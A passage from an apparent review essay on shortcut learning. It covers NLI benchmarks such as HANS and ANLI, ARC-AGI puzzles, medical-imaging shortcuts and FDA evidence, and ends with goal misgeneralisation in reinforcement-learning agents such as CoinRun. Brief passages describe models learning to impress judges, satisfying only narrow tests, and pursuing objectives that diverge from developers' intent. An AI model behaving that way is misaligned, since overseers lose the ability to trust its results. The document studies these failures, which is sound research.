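Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap again predicts "entailment", this time incorrectly.

Ordinary training does little to discourage this rule. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn them as an exception and still apply the rule to everything else.

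McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, using 30 sentence templates to generate 30,000 examples. The overlap rule gives the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the rest. They trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS. Guessing would score 50% in each cell of the table.

| Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy when it follows from the premise | BERT's accuracy when it does not |
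|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, rearranged | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause from the premise | 98% | 16% |

On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right. Workers recruited online also found the test hard, averaging 76%, but they were about as accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise as when it did not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

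McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the model's design. Other research had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the information it needed but had not learned to use it for inference. The bird classifiers that could recognise birds but relied on the background had a similar problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the same templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% throughout HANS.

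They then checked whether BERT had just learned the templates. In one test, they left out of the additional training the examples in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis, but kept those in which it does not. BERT got all the omitted examples wrong, probably because it had learned that passive premises never imply the hypothesis. The additional training worked better on a separate dataset about comparisons. On the pairs where word overlap misleads, it raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. By Lakatos's standard this repair was partly progressive, because it helped on a kind of sentence that the additional training had not included, but it often failed outside the cases that had prompted it.

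### Tests built to defeat the best model

While some researchers were studying these failures, others were building systems that left little room for improvement on existing benchmarks. GLUE, which combined nine language tasks including MultiNLI, appeared in 2018. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-experts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks. They asked other researchers for suggestions, received about 30, and dropped those that BERT already did well on. They expected significant progress to require "substantive innovations" in several areas.

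SuperGLUE was a response to high scores on GLUE more than to shortcuts. Its designers chose tasks for their difficulty, but a task that is difficult for BERT can still contain artefacts that a stronger model will exploit. They did keep a separate set of diagnostic sentences, written by experts, on which GLUE's best models had scored far below people. But *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that researchers came to treat the main GLUE score as a general marker of progress in language understanding. Eight or nine tasks are not enough to show such general progress.

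Adversarial data collection was a more direct response to shortcuts. A person sees a premise and a label, and writes a hypothesis that the current best model will get wrong. Other people check that the label is right. Researchers then train a stronger model on the new examples, and the writers try to fool that one. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes ANLI, a dataset built over three such rounds. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 43% on each of the last two rounds when trained on ANLI alone.

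A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5% on those rounds, and 51.0% on the first. Guessing would score about 33%, so the hypotheses contained clues to the answer even though their writers were trying to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* takes the scores on the later rounds as evidence that the test is difficult, because a model that also reads the premise scores almost no higher.

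Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public website covering inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Anyone could try to fool a model, and the proportion of successful attempts would measure how good the model was. They argued that worst-case performance matters more than the average when models are used in critical systems. They wrote that it was time to "radically rethink benchmarking", but also called their platform "a fairly conservative departure from the status quo", because it produced datasets for the same metrics as before. Dynabench changed who wrote the test and how often, but models were still trained on labelled examples and compared on accuracy, which is close to what the absorption view would predict.

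Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that a test built from examples that current models get wrong is not necessarily valid. Bowman had helped write both the study of annotation artefacts and SuperGLUE. Suppose model A gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, and a new test consists of those 10. Model B, which gets a different 10 wrong, will score 100% on the new test although it is no better than A. Researchers then have a reason to build models that are different rather than better. The method also removes the questions that the first model answers correctly, so the test may no longer cover skills that the task requires. ImageNet-A had a similar weakness.

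Kiela and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. For their fourth round of inference examples, they used two models with different architectures as opponents so that the data would not depend on one model's mistakes. This reduces the problem, but it doesn't show that the resulting test measures inference.

Bowman and Dahl wanted better i.i.d. tests instead. They asked for a valid test of the whole skill, reliable labels, enough examples to detect small differences, and no reward for harmful social biases. A test is valid in their sense if a clear improvement on it carries over to any other reasonable test of the same task. They admitted they knew no simple way to check this and that no benchmark for a broad language task met all four criteria. They also reported that SuperGLUE's eight tasks were effectively saturated less than two years after the benchmark appeared.

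### Larger models on the old tests

Developers meanwhile built much larger models, which could attempt a task after reading a few examples in the prompt instead of training on thousands. At first these models did badly on natural language inference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI's smaller models scored almost exactly at chance on ANLI, while GPT-3 showed "signs of life" on the third round. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (January 2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several.

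In November 2024, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families in *Lost in Inference*. With a few examples in the prompt, the best models scored 80–90% on some inference tests. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity about the right label in every one. No model exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI, though the larger ones did far better than a version of BERT trained for the task.

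These gains probably did not come from leaked answers. Madaan and colleagues looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) shared by test examples and the training data of two models they had trained themselves. The models scored practically the same with and without the overlapping examples. As with CLIP, the improvement came mainly from broader training rather than from fixes for a particular test. Du, He and colleagues had already noted in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) that RoBERTa beat the similarly sized BERT by about 20% on HANS, apparently because of how RoBERTa's developers had trained it on raw text.

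However, researchers had largely stopped looking. According to Madaan and colleagues, the GPT-3 paper was the only one introducing a major large language model that reported results on any inference benchmark. ANLI's designers had hoped the benchmark would keep changing as models improved, but developers switched to other tests while the best models still got 30% of its examples wrong.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

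A model that learns from examples in its prompt can also learn a shortcut from them. If all the examples that mention flowers are positive reviews, the model may label the next review that mentions flowers as positive. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these shortcuts from preferences the model acquired in training. As an example of such a preference, the paper cites a case in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right when the shift was 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common choices, and fewer than 3% for every other shift. The procedure is the same for any shift, so GPT-4 had not learned the general method, or at least could not apply it reliably.

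*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests for six types of shortcut. It found that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts when asked for an answer directly or after a few examples. This seems to conflict with the progress on HANS. A possible explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that larger models are better at learning new patterns from their prompts, including misleading ones.

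Yuan and colleagues also found that models relied much less on shortcuts when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. But a model can still take a shortcut within a step. In *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), models solved arithmetic word problems that contained irrelevant statements. GPT-4 selected an irrelevant statement in 21.1% of cases, and in 35.5% when the statement had misleading word overlap. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 35.5% and 67.1%. On simpler, artificial problems, GPT-4 made almost no such mistakes.

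### Right answers from unintended rules

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. One of the best-known tests of these reasoning models is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so it should be impossible to prepare for a particular one.

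ConceptARC is a simpler version, with 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside", "above" and "same". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives early scores of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested three reasoning models from that year. They presented the grids as tables of numbers, with a number for each colour, and allowed one attempt per puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1%, above the 73% people scored under the same limit.

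Beger and colleagues also asked the models for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. It worked on every example in the puzzle but failed on the new grid.

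The team classified the rules by hand. When o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. Gemini's figure was about the same and Claude's was about 19%, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues found that the reported rule matched the model's answer in more than 90% of the cases they examined, which is some evidence that the models reported the rules they had used.

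The comparison with people is less secure. About 19% of people's rules for correct answers could not be classified. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people given tables of numbers might also have based their rules on the numbers. A few examples rarely determine a single rule, as with the images of stars and moons, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake. But high scores on such puzzles had been taken as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and this study gives good reason to doubt that interpretation for the models it tested.

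When the puzzles were given as pictures, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the rules instead of overstating it. o3 gave the right answer for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often found the rule but failed to apply it, perhaps because it misread the grid.

### Leaked items and familiar formats

In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the public ARC-AGI puzzles in two forms that differed only in notation. One used the standard numbers, and the other replaced each number with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1.

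| Puzzles | Numbers (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues suspect that training on similar puzzles had adapted GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual format. Some of the drop could have a different cause, since Song and colleagues report that models also do worse on other tasks when strings such as "@#$" replace familiar labels. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the easier puzzles in the unfamiliar form, so most of its success did not depend on the numbers.

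Test-set leakage, in the narrow sense, means that a model has trained on the test questions. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on these puzzles, guard against it by keeping some puzzles secret. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe one set of 120 puzzles that nobody outside the organisation has seen and another 120 used to test commercial models. The second set carries some risk of leakage, because the organisers have to send the puzzles to the companies' servers.

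Keeping the test puzzles secret cannot prevent a model from becoming familiar with the type of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although its input contained only numbers. Those are the standard ARC colours for these numbers, so the model had evidently seen material about the test, though not necessarily the puzzle it was solving. Chollet and colleagues call this broader problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. They regard recent reasoning models as real progress but think the models' reasoning works only on subjects that their training has covered well.

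Scores still kept rising. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 76% and 60% for the average person. Most other models lost a much larger share of their score on the second set, which the survey attributes to difficulty in combining several rules. The survey rules out overfitting because the organisers had checked the scores on held-out puzzles. That check rules out memorised answers, but because the held-out puzzles were of the same kind and in the same format, it cannot rule out a shortcut that works on all of them. PASCAL VOC's test pictures could not expose the source tag for the same reason.

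In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation changed the format with *ARC-AGI-3*, which presents small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People could solve all of the games, but the best models of the time did badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces some of the failures to false analogies. The models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, because part of the screen looked similar, and chose their moves accordingly. This is a recognisable form of shortcut learning, since the models were misled by a surface resemblance that is usually informative.

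But the test was also flawed. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published later in 2026, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and at first found the same confusion, then discovered that the testing software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to start again each time. OpenAI attributes much of the confusion to settings like this. The company has an interest in better scores, but a threefold difference is too large to ignore. It also points to a user's demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so it was not wholly unfamiliar, but the win shows that the model could cope with at least some new games.

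### A proof nobody had written

The strongest evidence against the idea that language models succeed only through shortcuts is a mathematical proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), both in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, whereas mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

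None of the explanations for misleading test scores applies here. The models could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one. There were no labels that a careless worker could have given away, and no set of similar questions with a pattern in the answers. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A model that produces a valid proof has done the intended task even if it found some steps by crude association, unlike a model that recognises horses by a source tag.

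This rules out the general claim that language models score well only because the tests are flawed. The same models may still use shortcuts on other tasks, because whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the task. For example, the network that ignored the source tag on horse pictures still recognised aeroplanes by the borders of the image.

Checking also changes which answers people see. If a model produces a thousand attempted proofs and 999 contain a mistake, the checker rejects those, and the remaining proof is no less valid because of them. If the same model writes a thousand summaries of a legal dispute, no program can pick out the sound ones, and a reader may accept a summary because it is fluent and has the expected form. Developers can also use a checker in training to reward a model only for correct answers. For open-ended work they have to rely on somebody's judgement of quality,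 and the model may learn to produce whatever tends to impress the judge.

The puzzles lie somewhere between these cases. A program can test a proposed rule on a puzzle's worked examples and reject it if it fails, which helps a great deal. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025 a system of repeated attempts and feedback raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. But such a test would not have rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule about sorting shapes by size and colour number, which fitted every worked example and still gave the wrong answer, because a few examples, unlike a complete proof, allow more than one rule.

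Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that existing methods could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the subject well and the task provided feedback that a program could verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Models may do worse at open-ended work because they get less useful feedback on it, so the gap alone isn't evidence of shortcuts. But it does make success in mathematics a poor guide to a model's reliability at work that can't be checked automatically. Automatic checks also vary in strength. A program that passes a few software tests may have been written to satisfy only those tests, while Lean checks the whole proof.

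## Did failures in medical imaging change how models are tested?

Kuhn thought that an anomaly could bring on a crisis if it blocked an application people needed, as when errors in Ptolemy's astronomy kept people from making accurate calendars. Medical imaging is a good test of this because hospitals want programs that find disease in X-rays, and a program that relies on a shortcut may miss a patient's illness at a hospital with different equipment.

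### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one model on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They then tested all three on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with signs of pneumonia higher than a random one without them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

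| Training hospitals | New patients, same hospitals | The other of the two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals seems far better than the others in the first column because it could tell the hospitals apart. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, would give a score of 0.861.

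Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue, similar to the source tag on the horse pictures, was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease thus raised the network's score on the i.i.d. test and lowered it elsewhere.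 The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, and chance could explain why the two single-hospital networks scored lower there.

### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

In 2020 several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these models were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

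DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The models did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did the original models when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

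Heatmaps showed that the models sometimes relied on the lungs, but also on the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by altering X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a millionfold. Moving another negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture raised the odds about 700-fold. Almost none of the 1,000 random patches they tried for comparison had as large an effect. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease.

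### Responses other than leaderboards

Both teams wanted developers to test models at hospitals that had supplied no training data, a practice medical researchers call external validation. Like the controls that psychologists adopted after Clever Hans, this is a rule for running tests rather than a particular test. It can outlast any one dataset because each new hospital supplies new patients. Underspecification makes it more important, since two models with equal scores at the training hospital may score differently at another.

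External validation can still miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that looks for the tube could do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as old ones, so a model could use any difference in infection rates between men and women. They therefore wanted developers to inspect what a model relies on as well as test it at other hospitals.

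Researchers have also begun to inspect the data for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast helped predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can only find the kinds of shortcut that researchers think to test for.

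Reporting guidelines are a third response. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* describes one of them, CLAIM, as a checklist of 44 items, 30 of them about a study's methods. A study can follow most of the checklist without testing its model on outside data. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 34 imaging studies followed 71% of it on average, but only 11 included external validation.

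### How often researchers test elsewhere

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review, found that 169 studies, or 31% of the total, used external validation. Of these, 109 used data from outside institutions. Most of those 109 were from 2018 and 2019, so the practice seemed to be spreading. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% at the new institution. The changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop, so the average is little help to a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular model.

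Reviews from 2026 report very different rates of external validation. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found it in 69 of 91 studies. The figure was 11 of 40 in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, and 2 of 61 in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. The dental studies all concerned models designed to explain their decisions, so researchers who adopted that response to shortcuts often neglected external validation. The reviews selected their studies in different ways, so we can't combine their figures into a trend.

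External validation can also mean something close to ordinary benchmarking. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 trained a model on one public benchmark and tested it on another, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of BraTS, a series of brain tumour datasets. Few tested a model at independent hospitals. This is a mild form of absorption, since researchers met a demand for outside evidence by using one more benchmark.

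### What regulators require

In the United States, a company usually brings an imaging program to market through the 510(k) route, by showing that the program is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, note that this route does not require independent clinical data. They read the public summaries for 717 radiology devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by June 2024. Only 29% of the summaries mentioned clinical testing, 8% mentioned a test that included a human user, and 5% mentioned a prospective test, which follows new patients instead of using old records.

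Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as survival or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind. They report that FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk devices.

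We can't tell from these figures how many devices had passed a test at an outside hospital, because a company can run one without registering a trial. The public record often lacks this information too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 18.4% of 691 device summaries included where the company had tested its device. The FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish, but a hospital choosing between devices can't use it.

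Europe's Medical Device Regulation requires more. A company must provide clinical evidence and monitor its product after sale, though the evidence is not public. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, compared the published research on European products in 2020 and 2023. The share of products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% to 66%, and the share of studies with data from several centres rose from 30% to 41%. The share of studies independent of the seller fell from 49% to 45%, and the share with a prospective design fell from 19% to 16%, but neither fall was statistically significant. Companies brought 4 new products to market in 2022, down from 44 in 2020, which Antonissen and colleagues attribute partly to the stricter rules and partly to a saturated market.

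### Medical questions without the picture

By 2025 companies were reporting how general-purpose models scored on medical questions with pictures. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the picture and 67.6% without it. A good doctor can often make a diagnosis from the patient's history, so answering correctly without the picture is not necessarily a fault.

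Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which was the right response. The team then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the original wrong options must have helped it find the right one. Its accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so it could also make good use of an image.

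In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to pair particular pictures with particular answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, when asked about images that nobody had supplied, confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Some of that accuracy was luck, because one of the benchmarks consisted of yes-or-no questions.

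Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests of natural language inference.

Asadi and colleagues write that "creating new benchmarks does not solve the fundamental problem," because companies will train later models on any public test. They propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. The best model stayed in first place on all three, but second and third place changed on two. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter removes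 questions whose text suggests the right answer and keeps those whose text points to a wrong one, so the lower score probably understates the model's ability to interpret images.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the failure to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H measure how uncertain the answer is. Compared with the best possible model, the best one that ignores images has an average loss that is higher by

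H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the information that the image adds beyond the question. If the questions are nearly enough to predict the answers, a model can perform almost as well without using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to handle them.

Ahmed and colleagues added such examples and trained models to decline to answer them. In 15 experiments with 10 models, the share of answers given without a valid image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. It also fell from 38% to 5% on a benchmark they had not used in training, which makes the repair progressive in Lakatos's sense. But the models sometimes declined when the image was valid. One did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases, depending on the random seed. The improvement came from the added examples. A new loss term derived directly from their theory had barely changed the failure rate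 when they tried it alone.

Researchers are again turning the failure into benchmarks. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) cites two recent ones for medical models, one with "broken visual evidence" and one with degraded images.

### Why there was no crisis

Shortcuts did hold back one application, COVID-19 imaging. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcuts were a major reason. But doctors had laboratory tests for the virus and could manage without the models. Shortcuts did not block applications in the rest of radiology, where regulators kept authorising devices and hospitals could buy them. Shortcuts are also harder to notice than a calendar's drift from the seasons, which anyone could see, because a doctor can't tell that a device relies on the scanner's markings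 unless somebody tests for it.

Many medical researchers revised the assumption behind test scores even though there was no crisis. The reviews from 2026 treat a high score at the training hospital as weak evidence and count missing external validation as a defect, even where most studies have it. This contradicts the claim that researchers who met shortcuts left the assumption alone, but it is better seen as an exception than a refutation, because medicine already had standards of evidence that did not come from leaderboards. Those standards did not carry over to general-purpose models. Their developers went back to citing scores on medical questions, and outside researchers had to find out how many of the questions the models could answer without looking at the images.

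## Shortcuts in what a model pursues

A network that mistakes a hospital's metal token for a sign of pneumonia gives a wrong answer, which a doctor may still correct. An agent, a program that chooses a series of actions, can do more harm with a similar mistake. For example, a hospital robot trained only on parcels for the pharmacy could learn either to follow the address on the parcel or to go to the pharmacy. If it learned to go to the pharmacy and somebody hands it a parcel for the operating theatre, it will open doors, avoid patients and recover from wrong turns as well as ever, but it will take the parcel to the pharmacy.

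### From reliability to goals

Early work on AI safety treated distribution shift as a problem of reliability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) asked how a system could keep behaving well in an environment unlike the one it was trained in, or at least recognise the change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) raised a different worry, that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might agree with the developers' only on the training data.

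Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a related failure, in which an agent stays competent after a shift but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. They think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. Their argument is about how bad a failure can get, not how often failures happen. Capability failures can also kill people, for example when a self-driving car doesn't detect a lorry.

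### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

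They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had trained on 100,000 different levels, from a suite of games designed to encourage robust generalisation, but the coin was at the end of every one.

Three other games gave similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
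|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line is the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

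The agent in the last game sometimes spent the rest of its time trying to pick up the pictures of keys in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests did.

The agent's score in CoinRun is hard to interpret, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that such an agent gets the coin 55.5% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent got it 3.6 percentage points more often, and the paper suggests that this may be only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only its 59% success rate might conclude that it was pursuing the coin with moderate skill.

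More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more variation reduced the misses further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

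These remedies require someone to know that position is the shortcut. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward there, and that went back for a coin where the ordinary agent got stuck. This approach requires less of the developers, but the agent still had to encounter the shift before it could adapt.

### What the word "goal" adds

One could object that "goal" is just a grander name for a learned feature, and that the word encourages people to imagine desires in a program that plays a video game. All of this can be described without mentioning goals. Position predicted reward in training, so the network learned to use position, much as another network learned to tell stars from moons by their location.

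Langosco and colleagues have a formal answer. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. In one, the system is an agent steering towards some reward R. In the other, it is a device d, which responds to what it observes in a fixed way without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or devices:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over rewards R

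p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here η measures how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid. One simulated system always took the shortest path to the place where the target used to be. The other wandered at random until it crossed a route it had memorised, then followed it to the same place. Both behaviours reflect the target's fixed position in the training data, but the calculation gave the first system a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second about 0.07. Saying that a system has a goal, rather than only a learned feature, therefore predicts that it will find a way round a new obstacle.

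The distinction also affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and an estimate of which outcomes are good. A better model of the world should make the agent less clumsy, but if the estimate is wrong, the agent will also plan more competently for the wrong outcome. Improvements that usually help under distribution shift could then do harm.

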